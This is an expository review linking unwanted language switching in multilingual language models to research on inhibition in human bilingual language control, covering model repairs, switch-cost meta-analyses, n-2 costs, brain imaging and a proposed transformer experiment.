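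This advantage works like a default language built into the last step, and the model has to overcome it in every Thai sentence. A slip can then happen without any fault at that moment, because the usual push towards Thai might be too weak when the choice between languages is close. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that vector length can't explain slips between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors, or between two languages with short ones.

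The best evidence that a competing language is unusually strong before a switch comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which tracked a Chinese-language feature in the tokens before an unexpected switch to Chinese. It measured the feature's pre-activation, the value before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, so it could detect changes while the feature was still inactive. On average, this value rose before the first Chinese token. Weak activation of the target language would not by itself cause that rise. The cause could be a failure to suppress Chinese or something in the text that favoured Chinese, and distinguishing between them would require finding what feeds into the feature.

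### When meaning overpowers language

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a case study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies small groups of neurons and describes two interacting processes. One maintains the target language, and the other represents the meaning of the answer across languages. In this account, switching tends to happen when the meaning process, rather than a rival language, becomes too influential and weakens control over the output language.

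An invented example shows how this could happen with no suppression in the model. Suppose the meaning adds 6 to the score for "large" and 5 to the score for "grand", and a signal for French adds 3 to the score for "grand". "Grand" then scores higher, by 8 to 6. If the contribution of the meaning doubles, "grand" still leads, by 13 to 12. If it quadruples, "large" leads by 24 to 23, although the French signal is as strong as before. If the meaning process also weakens the French signal, as the case study describes, a smaller increase is enough to put "large" ahead.

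The example works only because the meaning favours the English word from the start. If the meaning contributed equally to both words, strengthening it could not make "large" win. This account of slips therefore depends on a default language, and it predicts that models should slip into the languages closest to their shared concepts, which fits Llama 3's slips into English. It is also the account of slips closest to routing, because it resembles a speaker in La Heij's theory whose message contains a strong meaning and a weak language cue.

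### Repairs

Researchers have found several ways to reduce slips, and most of them act on the wrong language rather than the right one.

| Repair | Wrong language | Right language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens in the wrong script | Removed from the candidates | Unchanged | Answers with Latin letters fall from 12.1% to 2.0% in Qwen3-8B |
| Subtract the Chinese feature | Lowered | Not changed directly | Fewer switches, and fewer still with larger subtractions |
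| Set 100 late neurons to zero | Probably loses support | May also be released | Lines in the right language rise from 36% to 78% in Llama 3 8B |
| Limit language features during training | Lowered | Not changed directly | Switches fall by more than half |
| Change the activity of target-language neurons | Not changed directly | Strengthened | Wrong-language output falls by 0.83% on average |
| Train only the final layers | Unknown | Unknown | Over 98% of output in the right language |

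Zhang and colleagues built a gate, a small network that reads the model's final vector and predicts which scripts may come next. It removes candidates in any other script before the model picks a token. This is much like the language-specific selection that Costa and colleagues proposed for bilinguals, where words in the other language may be active but aren't candidates. Translation quality stayed about the same, but the gate also removed some wanted English. On sentences where Latin letters were acceptable, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that used them fell from 46% to 26%, compared with 38% of the reference translations.

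The gate's success shows that the final vector usually contains enough information to tell which script should come next, even when the highest logit belongs to a token in the wrong script. At most slips, therefore, the signal for the target language is still present, but something outweighs it in the last step.

*Qwen-Scope* reports weakening the competing language more precisely, by subtracting a multiple of the Chinese feature's direction from the final-layer vector at the token just before the switch. Subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from disturbing the model in general. *SASFT* applies the same idea while a model is trained on examples, teaching it to keep the values of particular language features at suitable levels.

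Nie and colleagues chose their 100 neurons by measuring how much each one raised the log probability of the wrong token *w* at a confusion point:

importance = log *p*(*w* | with the neuron) − log *p*(*w* | without it).

Most of the important neurons were in the final layers. Switching off the neurons that were most often important did not help. The best results came from switching off those whose importance fell most in the multilingual version of the model, which also worked on prompts from a different source. The share of lines in the right language rose from 24% to 89% in Chinese, but only from 24% to 40% in Korean. Accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 1.5 points.

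These neurons could raise the log probability of an English word either by promoting English or by lowering the Korean or Chinese alternatives. If they promote English, slips occur because the rival language has too much support. But some of the 100 neurons might instead suppress the target language, as in the theory of Saha and colleagues, and switching them off would remove that suppression.

By comparison, strengthening the target language seems to work less well. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues intervened on language neurons in models trained to follow instructions, using prompts that named the target language. The benefit was small and varied between models and tasks. The intervention often made words in the target language more likely, but not the most likely, and it also changed the content of the answers.

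This doesn't show that slips come from strong rival languages rather than a weak target language. Models given explicit instructions may make few slips for a repair to remove, and Tang and colleagues had much more success turning up a language's neurons in Llama 2. The studies also chose neurons differently. Nie and colleagues picked neurons for their effect on slips, while Xie and colleagues picked them for their link to a language.

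Fixing wrong-language output by training gives even less evidence about whether the target language is strengthened or its rivals are weakened. Tamo et al., in *LinguaMap*, trained only the final layers of Qwen3-32B and Bloom-7.1B, or 3 to 5% of their parameters, and matched the results of training the whole model. The ICML case study likewise reduced switching by training a very small set of language neurons. These results support the view that late layers and a few neurons control the output language, but either change, or both, could explain the improvement.

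A repair that clearly lowers the scores of words in the wrong language still can't show why the model made the error. Suppose "grand" scored 5 and lost to "large", which scored 6, because the boost to "grand" was too small. Subtracting 3 from the score for "large" corrects the answer, although the error had nothing to do with suppression.

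## Whether choosing one language leaves an after-effect

A speaker who suppresses Spanish to say "dog" should find Spanish harder to use for a while afterwards, unless the suppression ends as soon as the word is spoken. Routing wouldn't cause this difficulty, because it doesn't lower the activity of Spanish words. An after-effect can therefore be evidence of suppression even when every word is in the right language. Psychologists have used this reasoning since Meuter and Allport's experiment with digits, and researchers could apply it to language models too.

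### Two well-known effects in 73 studies

Researchers commonly treat unequal switch costs and reversed language dominance as signs of inhibition. In *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*, Miriam Gade and four co-authors examined how dependable the two effects are. They gathered 73 studies, available by April 2021, in which people switched between two languages while naming pictures or digits or reading words aloud. Meuter and Allport's experiment was not among them. The studies contained 239 combinations of participants, languages and conditions, each with four average response times, for switching to and staying in the dominant and the weaker language.

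The analysis fitted one equation to all these averages:

response time = β₀ + β₁*D* + β₂*T* + β₃*DT* + differences between studies.

*D* is −1 for the dominant language and +1 for the weaker one, and *T* is −1 for staying and +1 for switching. The average switch cost is therefore 2β₂. The dominant language is slower than the weaker one by −2β₁, and its switch cost is larger by −4β₃. The estimates were −4.44 for β₁, 27.13 for β₂ and −3.0 for β₃. The table converts these estimates, and those from two narrower analyses, into milliseconds. Each bracketed range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, according to the model.

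| Data | Switch cost | Extra switch cost for the dominant language | Extra time in the dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 54 (43 to 65) | 12 (−11 to 34) | 9 (−3 to 21) |
| Cued switching only | 57 (45 to 69) | 15 (−8 to 38) | 8 (−4 to 19) |
| Cued, with little or no time to prepare | 59 (45 to 74) | 12 (−16 to 39) | 18 (4 to 32) |

People are clearly slower when they switch. The other two effects are in the direction that inhibition predicts, but only one of the six ranges for them excludes zero. The equation also predicted the data equally well without the β₃ term.

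The exception is that dominance reversed when people had hardly any time to prepare. The original article reported no dominance effect in this analysis. Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021) corrected this in *Correction* after a reader noticed the error, and added that the effect appeared in none of the main analyses. One positive result among several analyses is modest support for proactive inhibition.

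The meta-analysis shows that switch costs are not reliably unequal, but a difference could still exist, since the pooled range reaches 34 milliseconds. Single experiments are often too small to detect a difference of that size. Timofeeva and colleagues tested 21 Spanish-Basque speakers and found no statistically significant difference, although the measured costs were 106 milliseconds for switching into Spanish and 73 for switching into Basque. Their data were less than twice as likely under equal costs as under unequal ones.

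Gade and her co-authors also looked for conditions under which the asymmetry might appear. On Green's account, it should be largest in people whose languages differ most in strength. They divided each group's proficiency in the weaker language by its proficiency in the dominant one, which gave ratios from 23% to 114%, and found no sign that the ratio mattered. The test was weak because most of the proficiency ratings were the participants' own and the data added little to the initial assumptions. They assumed at the start that the relevant coefficient was probably within about 20 of zero, and they ended with a range of −15 to 14. Stronger evidence against the link comes from a later experiment they cite, which had more than 400 participants and an objective test of proficiency, and also found that balance between the languages made no difference.

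They also found little support for the idea that proactive and reactive inhibition compensate for each other. If they do, the slowdown from switching into the dominant language should shrink as responses in that language become slower overall. The correlation across the 239 conditions was in that direction but very weak (−0.12) and not statistically significant.

An average can hide effects that are reliable in particular groups. *Multilingualism at the Market* reports that five experiments with fairly proficient Dutch-English speakers all found both equal switch costs and reversed dominance. A sixth found the same when participants produced whole sentences instead of single words. Reversed dominance may therefore be real and repeatable for some speakers and tasks, though nobody yet knows which.

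### Choosing freely and following a cue

Even a reliable reversal of dominance does not necessarily come from inhibition. Liu and colleagues compared picture naming in a single language with two conditions in which participants mixed two languages. In one, a coloured frame indicated which language to use. In the other, participants used whichever language came to mind first, though they had to use both. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for naming without the extra listening task.

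| Language | One language only | Cued mixing | Voluntary mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (dominant) | 783 | 988 | 777 |
| English | 826 | 870 | 732 |

English was faster than Chinese in both kinds of mixing, but for different reasons. Following a cue slowed Chinese by 205 milliseconds and English by only 44, as expected if participants were inhibiting Chinese. The results fit less well with participants boosting English, because English also became slower, although the general difficulty of following cues could have masked a boost.

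When participants chose which language to use, Chinese responses hardly changed and English responses became 94 milliseconds faster. Inhibition isn't needed to explain this result. Someone who answers in English only when the English word comes quickly will have fast English responses, because they answer in Chinese when the English word is slow to come.

Switching languages took participants 87 to 112 milliseconds longer than staying in the same one when a cue set the language, and 39 to 50 milliseconds longer when they chose it themselves. The smaller delay fits the view that free choice requires less control, but it may not be an after-effect. People who have just spoken English may switch to Chinese because they are slow to think of the next English word, and the time they spend trying to think of it would then be counted as part of the switching delay.

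### What goes into a switch cost

Several processes contribute to an ordinary switch cost. *On the Reliability of Switching Costs Across Time and Domains* lists reading the cue, activating a new set of rules and inhibiting the previous one. Tong, Koch and Philipp (2025), in *The influence of prediction on bilingual language production*, add lingering activation of the language the speaker has just left. They also cite an experiment in which switch costs fell markedly only when participants could predict both the language and the word, so part of the cost seems to come from preparing a particular answer.

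The previous word matters as well. In *The Interplay Between Language Form and Concept During Language Switching* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2020), 39 Chinese-English speakers named pictures that either repeated the previous object or showed a different one. Averaged over both languages, switching slowed naming by 134 milliseconds for a repeated object and by about 50 for an unrelated one. This looks like suppression of individual words, since saying "chair" in English should suppress the Chinese word for chair more than the Chinese word for apple.

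However, much of the difference comes from the trials without a switch. Saying "chair" twice in a row is very easy, which makes any switch look slow by comparison. On switch trials, people were faster when the object was the same (861 milliseconds) than when it was unrelated (about 940). If saying "chair" suppressed its translation, the benefit of having just thought about a chair outweighed the suppression.

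### Returning to a language left two trials ago

Comparing two kinds of switch avoids most of these problems. Suppose someone switches among Spanish, English and French. In the sequence Spanish–English–Spanish, they return to a language they used two trials earlier, whereas in French–English–Spanish, they have gone longer without using Spanish. Both sequences end with a switch from English to Spanish, so reading a new cue, changing the goal and overcoming leftover interference from English should take equally long in each.

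The two sequences differ in how recently the speaker used Spanish. Leftover activation of Spanish should make the first sequence easier, whereas suppression that is still wearing off should make it harder. In their work with three languages, Philipp and Koch found that speakers took longer in the first sequence. Psychologists call this extra time an n-2 repetition cost.

Babcock and Vallesi (2015), in *Language control is not a one-size-fits-all languages process*, report that studies of language switching have consistently found an n-2 repetition cost, meaning that speakers are slower to return to a language they recently switched away from. Declerck, Thoma and colleagues, in *Highly Proficient Bilinguals Implement Inhibition*, found this cost in highly proficient speakers too. That is a problem for Costa and colleagues' proposal that such speakers stop relying on inhibition. The main evidence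 for the proposal is equal switch costs, which are a less direct measure of inhibition.

N-2 costs are the best evidence that people suppress a language they have just left, but only if they inhibit recently used languages more strongly. While a speaker is using English, Spanish and French are both competitors, and the inference assumes that the more recently used of the two receives more inhibition. This is plausible, because recent use would leave that language more active. It is also unclear what the speaker suppresses. People show n-2 costs when they switch among tasks that don't involve words, so the speaker could be inhibiting the instruction "use Spanish" rather than Spanish words.

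The evidence is also limited. Gade and her co-authors left n-2 experiments out of their meta-analysis because there were few of them and because managing three languages may involve different processes from managing two. *The concept of inhibition in bilingual control*, published later in *Psychological Review* (2023), argues that all four effects that researchers attribute to inhibition, including n-2 costs, need more empirical work.

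### Naming after a block in the other language

To test for the fourth effect, the blocked language-order effect, researchers have people name a series of pictures in one language and then a series in the other, with no rapid switching. They compare performance in each language when it comes first and when it comes second. If speakers suppress their dominant language throughout a first series in their weaker language, the dominant language should be harder to use in the second series.

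de Bruin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual language control during single-language production*, tested just over 100 Mandarin-English speakers this way. Most pictures appeared in both series, and people are faster the second time they see a picture. English gained 188 milliseconds from coming second, but Mandarin gained only 85. Some pictures appeared only once, which removes the benefit of repetition. On these, Mandarin was 40 milliseconds slower after English, while English was no slower after Mandarin.

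Because these pictures were new, suppression of particular words can't explain the slowing, so something had affected Mandarin as a whole. A little extra caution may have contributed to the slowing, since answers to the new pictures were also slightly more accurate in the second series.

The test needs new pictures in the second series because people name pictures faster once they have practiced with them. *What about proactive language control?* describes several studies that found faster naming in the second series, which this practice may explain. When Branzi and colleagues gave Catalan-Spanish speakers different pictures in each series, naming became slower in their first language but not in their second.

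The after-effect lasts at least a few minutes, according to studies that de Bruin and colleagues review. *Tracking Components of Bilingual Language Control in Speech Production* notes that reading a list of words aloud in the second language is enough to produce it.

Blocked naming is good evidence that using a weaker language makes the dominant one temporarily less accessible, but weaker evidence that the speaker suppressed the dominant language. De Bruin and colleagues point out that speakers might instead activate English so strongly that it stays active and interferes with Mandarin. Response times can't distinguish these explanations, because both suppressed Mandarin and lingering activation of English would slow Mandarin naming.

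The experiment also tested whether language control adapts to a person's surroundings, as Green and Abutalebi propose. About half of the participants had just moved from China to Britain. Over the next seven months, Mandarin made up a much smaller share of their daily language use than before the move, but the after-effect stayed the same. The data were 3 to 4.5 times more likely if language control had not changed than if it had. Adaptation might take longer than seven months, but these results show no sign that it had begun.

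### Simulated bilinguals

Researchers who build an artificial speaker know whether it contains inhibition, so they can check which after-effects follow. Filippi and colleagues did this for their own experiment with Italian speakers, using two small neural networks that named words in two languages. In both networks, one language became dominant through training rather than by design. The networks controlled the choice of language differently, so the researchers could test which assumptions are enough to produce unequal switch costs. A successful simulation shows that a mechanism could be responsible, but a different mechanism might work equally well.

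*Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours* (2020) used Multilink, a model of word recognition and translation in which a node marks each word's language but does not inhibit anything. Multilink matched human results from one translation experiment but not from a second, more demanding one, where people showed signs of inhibition. The paper proposes letting the nodes suppress words in the other language, as they do in BIA. The two results suggest that speakers may need inhibition only when a task is hard, but it isn't known whether adding it to Multilink would fix the simulation.

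Recent simulations have mostly addressed other questions. Tsoukala, Broersma and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating code-switching using a neural network model of bilingual sentence production*, trained networks to represent balanced bilinguals and people with one dominant language, and studied how the networks mixed languages within sentences. Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling bilingual naming performance through laterally-connected SOMs*, gave a simulated bilingual vocabulary both excitatory and inhibitory connections. The model approximated Spanish-English speakers' accuracy and types of error in naming pictures, but it did not have to switch languages.

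### What could persist in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has no vocabulary that can stay suppressed for a few seconds. Its weights don't change while it writes. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of long conversations, explains that any adaptation has to come from processing the context. Programs store some results from earlier positions to save time, but these depend only on the earlier text, and recomputing them would give the same numbers.

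If a model suppresses English while writing a French word, the suppression can affect a later word only if an attention head carries information forward from the earlier position. The effect is the same whether the model chose the French word or a user typed it, because the choice leaves behind only the word itself.

People are somewhat like language models in this respect, because what they hear also affects what they say next. *If You Stay, It Might Be Easier* describes switch costs that carry over from understanding a partner's words to producing one's own. In *L1 production following brief L2 exposure*, Degani, Kreiner and Declerck (2024) present evidence that language control carries over between comprehension and production.

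Models have after-effects when they change tasks. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task changes within a conversation and found that many significantly reduced performance. Newer models still have trouble with earlier turns. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. A further exchange that changed nothing about the task lowered it by another 4 points. But on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy throughout.

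These after-effects look like persistence rather than suppression. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that a model's final answer usually stays close in meaning to its previous response, whether or not that response was good. By analogy, a model that has just written English might have more difficulty writing French because English still influences its output, even if it never suppressed French. But these experiments changed the task or its details, not the language.

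The nearest result on language comes from Deng and colleagues, who saw French features drop when a French noun ended a Spanish sentence. The drop was larger in the deeper layers, closer to where the model selects its output. But they compared this with the noun alone, which is a poor baseline for an after-effect because it has no context in any language. A better comparison would put the same noun after French text, Spanish text and material that belongs to no language, such as a row of digits.

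### Three ways to measure it

A transformer runs through the same layers for every token, so it has no response time to compare with a bilingual's. Researchers would need other measures, and three are available.

The simplest is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. When the word *w* belongs to only one language *L*, its surprisal has two parts:

−log *p*(*w*) = −log *p*(*L*) − log *p*(*w* | *L*).

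A word's surprisal is the sum of surprise about the language and surprise about the word given that language. Suppose a model has been writing English numbers and the next word is "huit", French for eight. If French words have a total probability of 0.2 and "huit" has 80% of that, the surprisal is 1.61 + 0.22 = 1.83. If the previous words had been French and the total were 0.95, the surprisal would be 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27. The whole difference comes from how probable French was, because the model predicts "huit" equally well in both cases once the language is settled.

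Total surprisal can therefore rise after a switch just because the switch was unexpected. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) trained small models on text that changed language either between sentences or within them. The models were worse at predicting text that switched between sentences, probably because it contains fewer clues about when the language will change. Switches in human writing are also a biased sample. *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design* (2024) confirms that Chinese writers tend to switch where the next word is hard to predict anyway. An experimenter should therefore construct the switches and give a cue before each one.

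Even with a cue, it can be unclear whether a model has suppressed French or boosted English. If it lowers the scores of all French words equally, the probability of each word given its language, *p*(*w* | *L*), doesn't change. Only the probability of the language, *p*(*L*), changes, and a boost to English would change it too. Comparing the logits of both languages' words with those of language-neutral tokens distinguishes suppression from a boost, as it does for ablations. Response times don't allow this comparison, which is why the blocked-naming results are ambiguous.

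A second measure is the layer at which the logit lens first ranks the target word above its translations. If this happens at a later layer for "huit" after English than after French, the model has needed more layers to reach the same word, which is the closest equivalent of a delay. The lens is biased towards some languages, but the bias should largely cancel out when the target word is the same and only the preceding language differs.

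Third, one could track language features after a switch. *SASFT* and *Qwen-Scope* tracked the pre-activation of a Chinese feature up to an unrequested switch into Chinese, and in *Qwen-Scope* it peaked at the switch. If the feature faded slowly after a model returned to Thai, that would be persistence. If it dropped below its usual level, that would suggest suppression.

### An experiment for language models

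Nobody appears to have measured a language switch cost or an n-2 repetition cost in a transformer. The experiment would take little compute, and it could use the numerals from Meuter and Allport as materials because they aren't specific to any language.

The model would read a long list of numerals, each followed by a symbol and the matching number word. The symbols would stand for French, German, English or "copy the numeral". Each language would have two symbols, as in the experiment by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, so that the symbol could change even when the language didn't. The order would be random, to stop the model from learning a pattern of switches.

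The last four trials would come in one of two orders:

- German, French, English, French
- French, German, English, French

Both versions contain the same trials and end with the same numeral and symbol. They differ only in how recently the model last used French, so the first is equivalent to Spanish–English–Spanish in the human task and the second to French–English–Spanish. A separate comparison would replace the English trial with one where the model copies the numeral, which involves no language. All scores in the table are relative to tokens that belong to no language.

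| View | After an English trial, compared with a copying trial | When French was more recent |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression that persists | French words score lower | French words score lower |
| Activation that persists | English words score higher | French words score higher |
| Routing by the current symbol alone | No difference | No difference |

If the language model overrides an English default and the suppression lasts, English words should remain more suppressed after a French trial than French words do after an English one. Green's model predicts the same asymmetry for a bilingual's dominant language.

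The comparison of orders is the more trustworthy of the two. Ordinary text rarely changes language from one word to the next, so a well-trained model might assign French a lower probability after English because English is usually followed by more English. That tendency can't explain a difference between two lists that both end by switching from English to French.

A researcher could look for the source of an after-effect by stopping the attention heads at the final position from attending to the English trial. If the scores of French words then recovered, information from that trial must have been lowering them. The researcher could also vary how long the model stays in English before switching. Zheng, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) did this with people in *Dynamics of inhibitory control during bilingual speech production*, having them name either short or long runs of pictures in one language.

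Finding an after-effect would tell us more than finding none. A model could suppress English separately at each French word without passing any information about it to later positions, so the absence of an after-effect would not rule out suppression.

The experiment would be especially useful on models that differ in whether their training text mixed languages. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* provides small models trained with and without mixed text, and *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) also adds mixed text to the training of bilingual models. If after-effects depend on habit, as the adaptive control hypothesis holds for people, models trained on sentences that mix two languages should have smaller after-effects than models trained only on text that keeps the languages separate.

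## Whether the control is general-purpose or specific to language

People show n-2 repetition costs even when they switch among tasks that involve no words, so the process that slows a speaker's return to Spanish may be domain-general rather than specific to language. Green's model predicts this, because in it the supervisory attentional system chooses between language schemas and also controls other actions. If Green is right, switching languages and switching between other tasks should engage the same brain regions, practice at one should help with the other, and brain damage that impairs one should usually impair both.

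The psychologist Kenneth Paap and his colleagues think instead that bilinguals control their languages with processes inside the language system, and that this is why speaking two languages rarely makes people better at other tasks. *Predictions about the Cognitive Consequences of Language Switching on Executive Functioning* summarises their view.

### The network proposed by Abutalebi and Green

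Jubin Abutalebi and David Green proposed that bilinguals control their languages with a network of brain regions. *Bilingual Cognitive Control in Language Switching* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2014) lists five regions, counting the left and right supramarginal gyri separately. The table combines that description with a later one from *Inhibitory control training reveals a common neurofunctional basis for generic executive functions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

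| Region | Location | Role in language control |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Midline, towards the front | Detects competition between the languages |
| Left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Upper side of the frontal lobe | Directs attention and resolves the competition |
| Left caudate nucleus | Deep in the brain | Helps select words, especially in the weaker language |
| Supramarginal gyri | Parietal lobes, on both sides | Keep the current task in mind |

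Green and Abutalebi also link the pre-supplementary motor area, next to the anterior cingulate, with detecting conflict. When a Spanish speaker has to say "dog", these midline regions would detect the competition between "dog" and "perro", and the prefrontal cortex would then resolve it.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex works with the cingulate and deeper brain regions to inhibit interference from a bilingual's other language. But according to Wu and colleagues, Abutalebi and his co-workers proposed in 2008 that the cingulate acts through the prefrontal cortex to strengthen the target language. If so, these regions could select "dog" by strengthening it, without suppressing "perro".

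All these regions also contribute to tasks that don't involve language. The caudate, for example, helps control voluntary movement, as *Broca Pars Triangularis Constitutes a “Hub” of the Language-Control Network* notes.

### What brain scans have in common

Most of the evidence for the network comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Researchers compare activity during language switching with activity during another task, and the result depends partly on which task they choose.

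An earlier meta-analysis by Luk and colleagues, described by Ma and colleagues, found eight regions that were more active when people switched languages than when they used only one. These included the caudate on both sides of the brain, but not the anterior cingulate or the supramarginal gyri. Luk and colleagues suggested that the comparison might have hidden activity in the supramarginal gyri. If these regions help people name pictures in any language, subtracting single-language naming from switching removes their contribution.

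Ma and colleagues tested this with 22 Chinese-English speakers, who silently named pictures in mixed or single-language blocks. Prefrontal and parietal regions were more active in mixed blocks than when participants looked at a cross, named pictures only in Chinese, or named them only in English. The caudate was more active in mixed blocks than in the first two conditions, but not more active than in English-only blocks, so it may respond to using the weaker language rather than to switching. Sulpizio (2020) likewise found, in a meta-analysis, that processing a second language engages regions associated with general control.

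If people need more general control to hold back a stronger language, unbalanced bilinguals should use these regions more than balanced ones. To test this, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *An Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analysis*, pooled 23 imaging studies of language switching. They looked for places in the brain where the activity peaks reported by different studies cluster.

| Analysis | Experiments | Participants | Regions |
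|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced bilinguals | 6 | 110 | Left precentral, medial frontal and fusiform gyri; right middle frontal gyrus and cuneus |
| Unbalanced bilinguals | 17 | 425 | Left superior frontal gyrus and inferior parietal lobe |
| Shared by both groups | 23 | 535 | Left precentral and medial frontal gyri |
| Stronger in unbalanced bilinguals | 23 | 535 | Left middle frontal gyrus, inferior frontal gyrus and precuneus |
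| Stronger in balanced bilinguals | 23 | 535 | None |

The shared medial frontal region overlaps with the part of the network that detects conflict, which supports Abutalebi and Green's account. The caudate doesn't appear in any row of the table.

Wang and colleagues conclude that unbalanced bilinguals rely more on general control, as Green's model predicts. The evidence for this difference is weaker than that for the shared regions. The method measures how consistently studies report activity at a location, not how strong that activity was, and there were almost three times as many experiments on unbalanced bilinguals as on balanced ones. The comparison between groups also used a looser statistical threshold than the separate analyses of each group. Since most of the studies didn't separate switches into the first language from switches into the second, the meta-analysis can't show whether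 the extra activity occurs when speakers have to hold back their stronger language.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Two tasks can activate the same brain region without depending on the same process. Training is a stronger test, because practicing a nonverbal task should change language switching only if the two share a process.

Wu and colleagues gave one group of Chinese-English bilinguals eight days of practice, about half an hour a day, on a version of the Simon task. Participants pressed the button on the side an arrow pointed to or the one on the opposite side, depending on the arrow's colour. A second group practised judging colours, and a third had no training. Before and after this period, all three groups named pictures in an MRI scanner, using Chinese or English according to the colour of a frame. The analysis included 59 people.

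In the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the extra activity on switch trials increased only in the group that had practised the Simon task. In the anterior cingulate it increased in all three groups, probably because everyone was doing the naming task for the second time. The caudate showed no training effect.

However, the training did not reduce the cost of switching languages. Wu and colleagues point instead to a correlation within the trained group, where people whose prefrontal activity increased more tended to show larger drops in switch costs (*r* = −0.44). The published *p*-value of 0.026 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test with 20 people gives about 0.05, and this was one of nine correlations, one for each of three regions in each of three groups.

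It is also unclear what the participants learned. Both the Simon task and the naming task used red and blue as cues, and Wu and colleagues suggest that trained participants may have devoted more resources to detecting the cue. Detecting cues would be a general-purpose skill, but a different one from inhibition.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Language switching training modulates the neural network of non-linguistic cognitive control*, looked for transfer in the other direction, from language switching to non-linguistic control. Twenty Chinese-English bilinguals practised switching languages for eight days, and another 20 had no training. The trained group's language switch cost fell from about 45 to 30 milliseconds, according to the fitted trend. Before and after training, both groups did a task that required switching between two rules for responding to arrows.

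Chen and colleagues modelled the connections among ten brain regions during the arrow task. After training, the group's map no longer included a connection from the right thalamus, deep in the brain, to the region around the anterior cingulate. The delay from switching rules hardly changed, at 24 milliseconds before training and 23 after. In the untrained group, it was 26 milliseconds both times.

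Wu and colleagues interpret more activity as a sign of better control, while Chen and colleagues interpret fewer connections as a sign of greater efficiency. Either interpretation could be right, but neither study found improved performance on the untrained task to support it. Together, the studies show that practice in one domain can change brain activity in the other, which is some evidence for shared processes.

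An experiment by Timmer, Calabria and Costa, cited by Chen and colleagues, provides better evidence of useful transfer. Two sessions of language switching reduced the loss of performance when switching between judging colours and judging shapes by more than naming pictures in separate blocks for each language did. Since both groups named pictures, the difference probably came from the switching. *Bilinguals Use Language-Control Brain Areas More Than Monolinguals* (Rodríguez-Pujadas, Sanjuán and colleagues, 2013) instead compared people with different lifelong language experience. Early bilinguals used language-control regions more than monolinguals did when switching between non-linguistic tasks, but performed no better.

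### After brain damage

If damage to one brain region made a patient switch uncontrollably between two languages they still knew, that would be good evidence that language control needs that region. Li, Emmorey and colleagues (2016), in *Functional Connectivity Reveals Which Language the "Control Regions" Control during Bilingual Production*, describe a case close to this, reported by Aglioti and colleagues. Damage to the left caudate disrupted the patient's ability to select a language, with more difficulty in the first language than the second. Other patients with damage there had about equal difficulty in both.

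These cases support a role for the caudate in language selection, but they don't fit the idea that it mainly serves the weaker language. They also leave open whether the patients had lost a general ability to choose between responses. To find out, researchers have to test the same patients on both verbal and nonverbal tasks.

Gray describes two bilingual patients whom Green and colleagues tested on language tasks and on a flanker task without language, in which people report the direction of one arrow and ignore the arrows around it. One patient, with damage below the cortex, had unusual difficulty with conflict in two language tasks but showed no effect of conflicting arrows. The other, with parietal damage, had difficulty with the arrows and with one of the language tasks.

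The first patient's results suggest that control over language can fail separately from general-purpose control. But healthy people are normally slower when the surrounding arrows conflict, so showing no slowing at all isn't clearly a sign of good control. With only two patients, the result could also be due to chance.

Gray's study compared 12 bilinguals who had aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, with 20 healthy bilinguals of similar age. In the language task, participants matched words by meaning, sometimes across languages. In the other task, they matched shapes or colours. Patients whose accuracy suffered more from conflict in one task also tended to suffer more in the other (*r* = 0.77), but the effects on their speed were not reliably correlated. The healthy participants showed no reliable correlation for accuracy or speed.

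Patients may therefore use general control when language becomes difficult, even if healthy speakers can manage without it. Gray similarly cautions that the correlation may reflect the overall demands of the tasks rather than language control.

### Weak links in healthy speakers

If the same process controls both languages and other tasks, people who switch languages well should also switch tasks well. The results are mixed. Two of the studies listed in *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* suggest a weak link. Prior and Gollan (2013) describe the transfer between the two as limited, and Segal, Stasenko and Gollan (2019) report dissociations between them. By contrast, *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* concludes that control of interference between languages depends mainly on general abilities.

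According to Gray, Calabria and colleagues found that in 11 Catalan-Spanish speakers with aphasia, interference from related words correlated with interference on a flanker task, but only in the weaker language. Interference from related words arises in choosing between words such as "dog" and "cat", which people who speak only one language also have to do.

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the processes are separate. A switch cost combines the random error of two average response times. If *r* is the true correlation between two abilities, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

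*r* √(*k*₁*k*₂).

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. In a sample of 20 people, such as Gray's healthy group, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss the link.

Researchers also have to decide how similar to make the two tasks. In *On the Connection Between Language Control and Executive Control*, people switched between naming a colour and naming a category, so that only the type of switch would differ from the language task. Any similarity in the results might then come from finding words, which both tasks require. If the second task has no words, the pictures and responses differ too, which makes a weak correlation harder to interpret.

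### Switching without being told to

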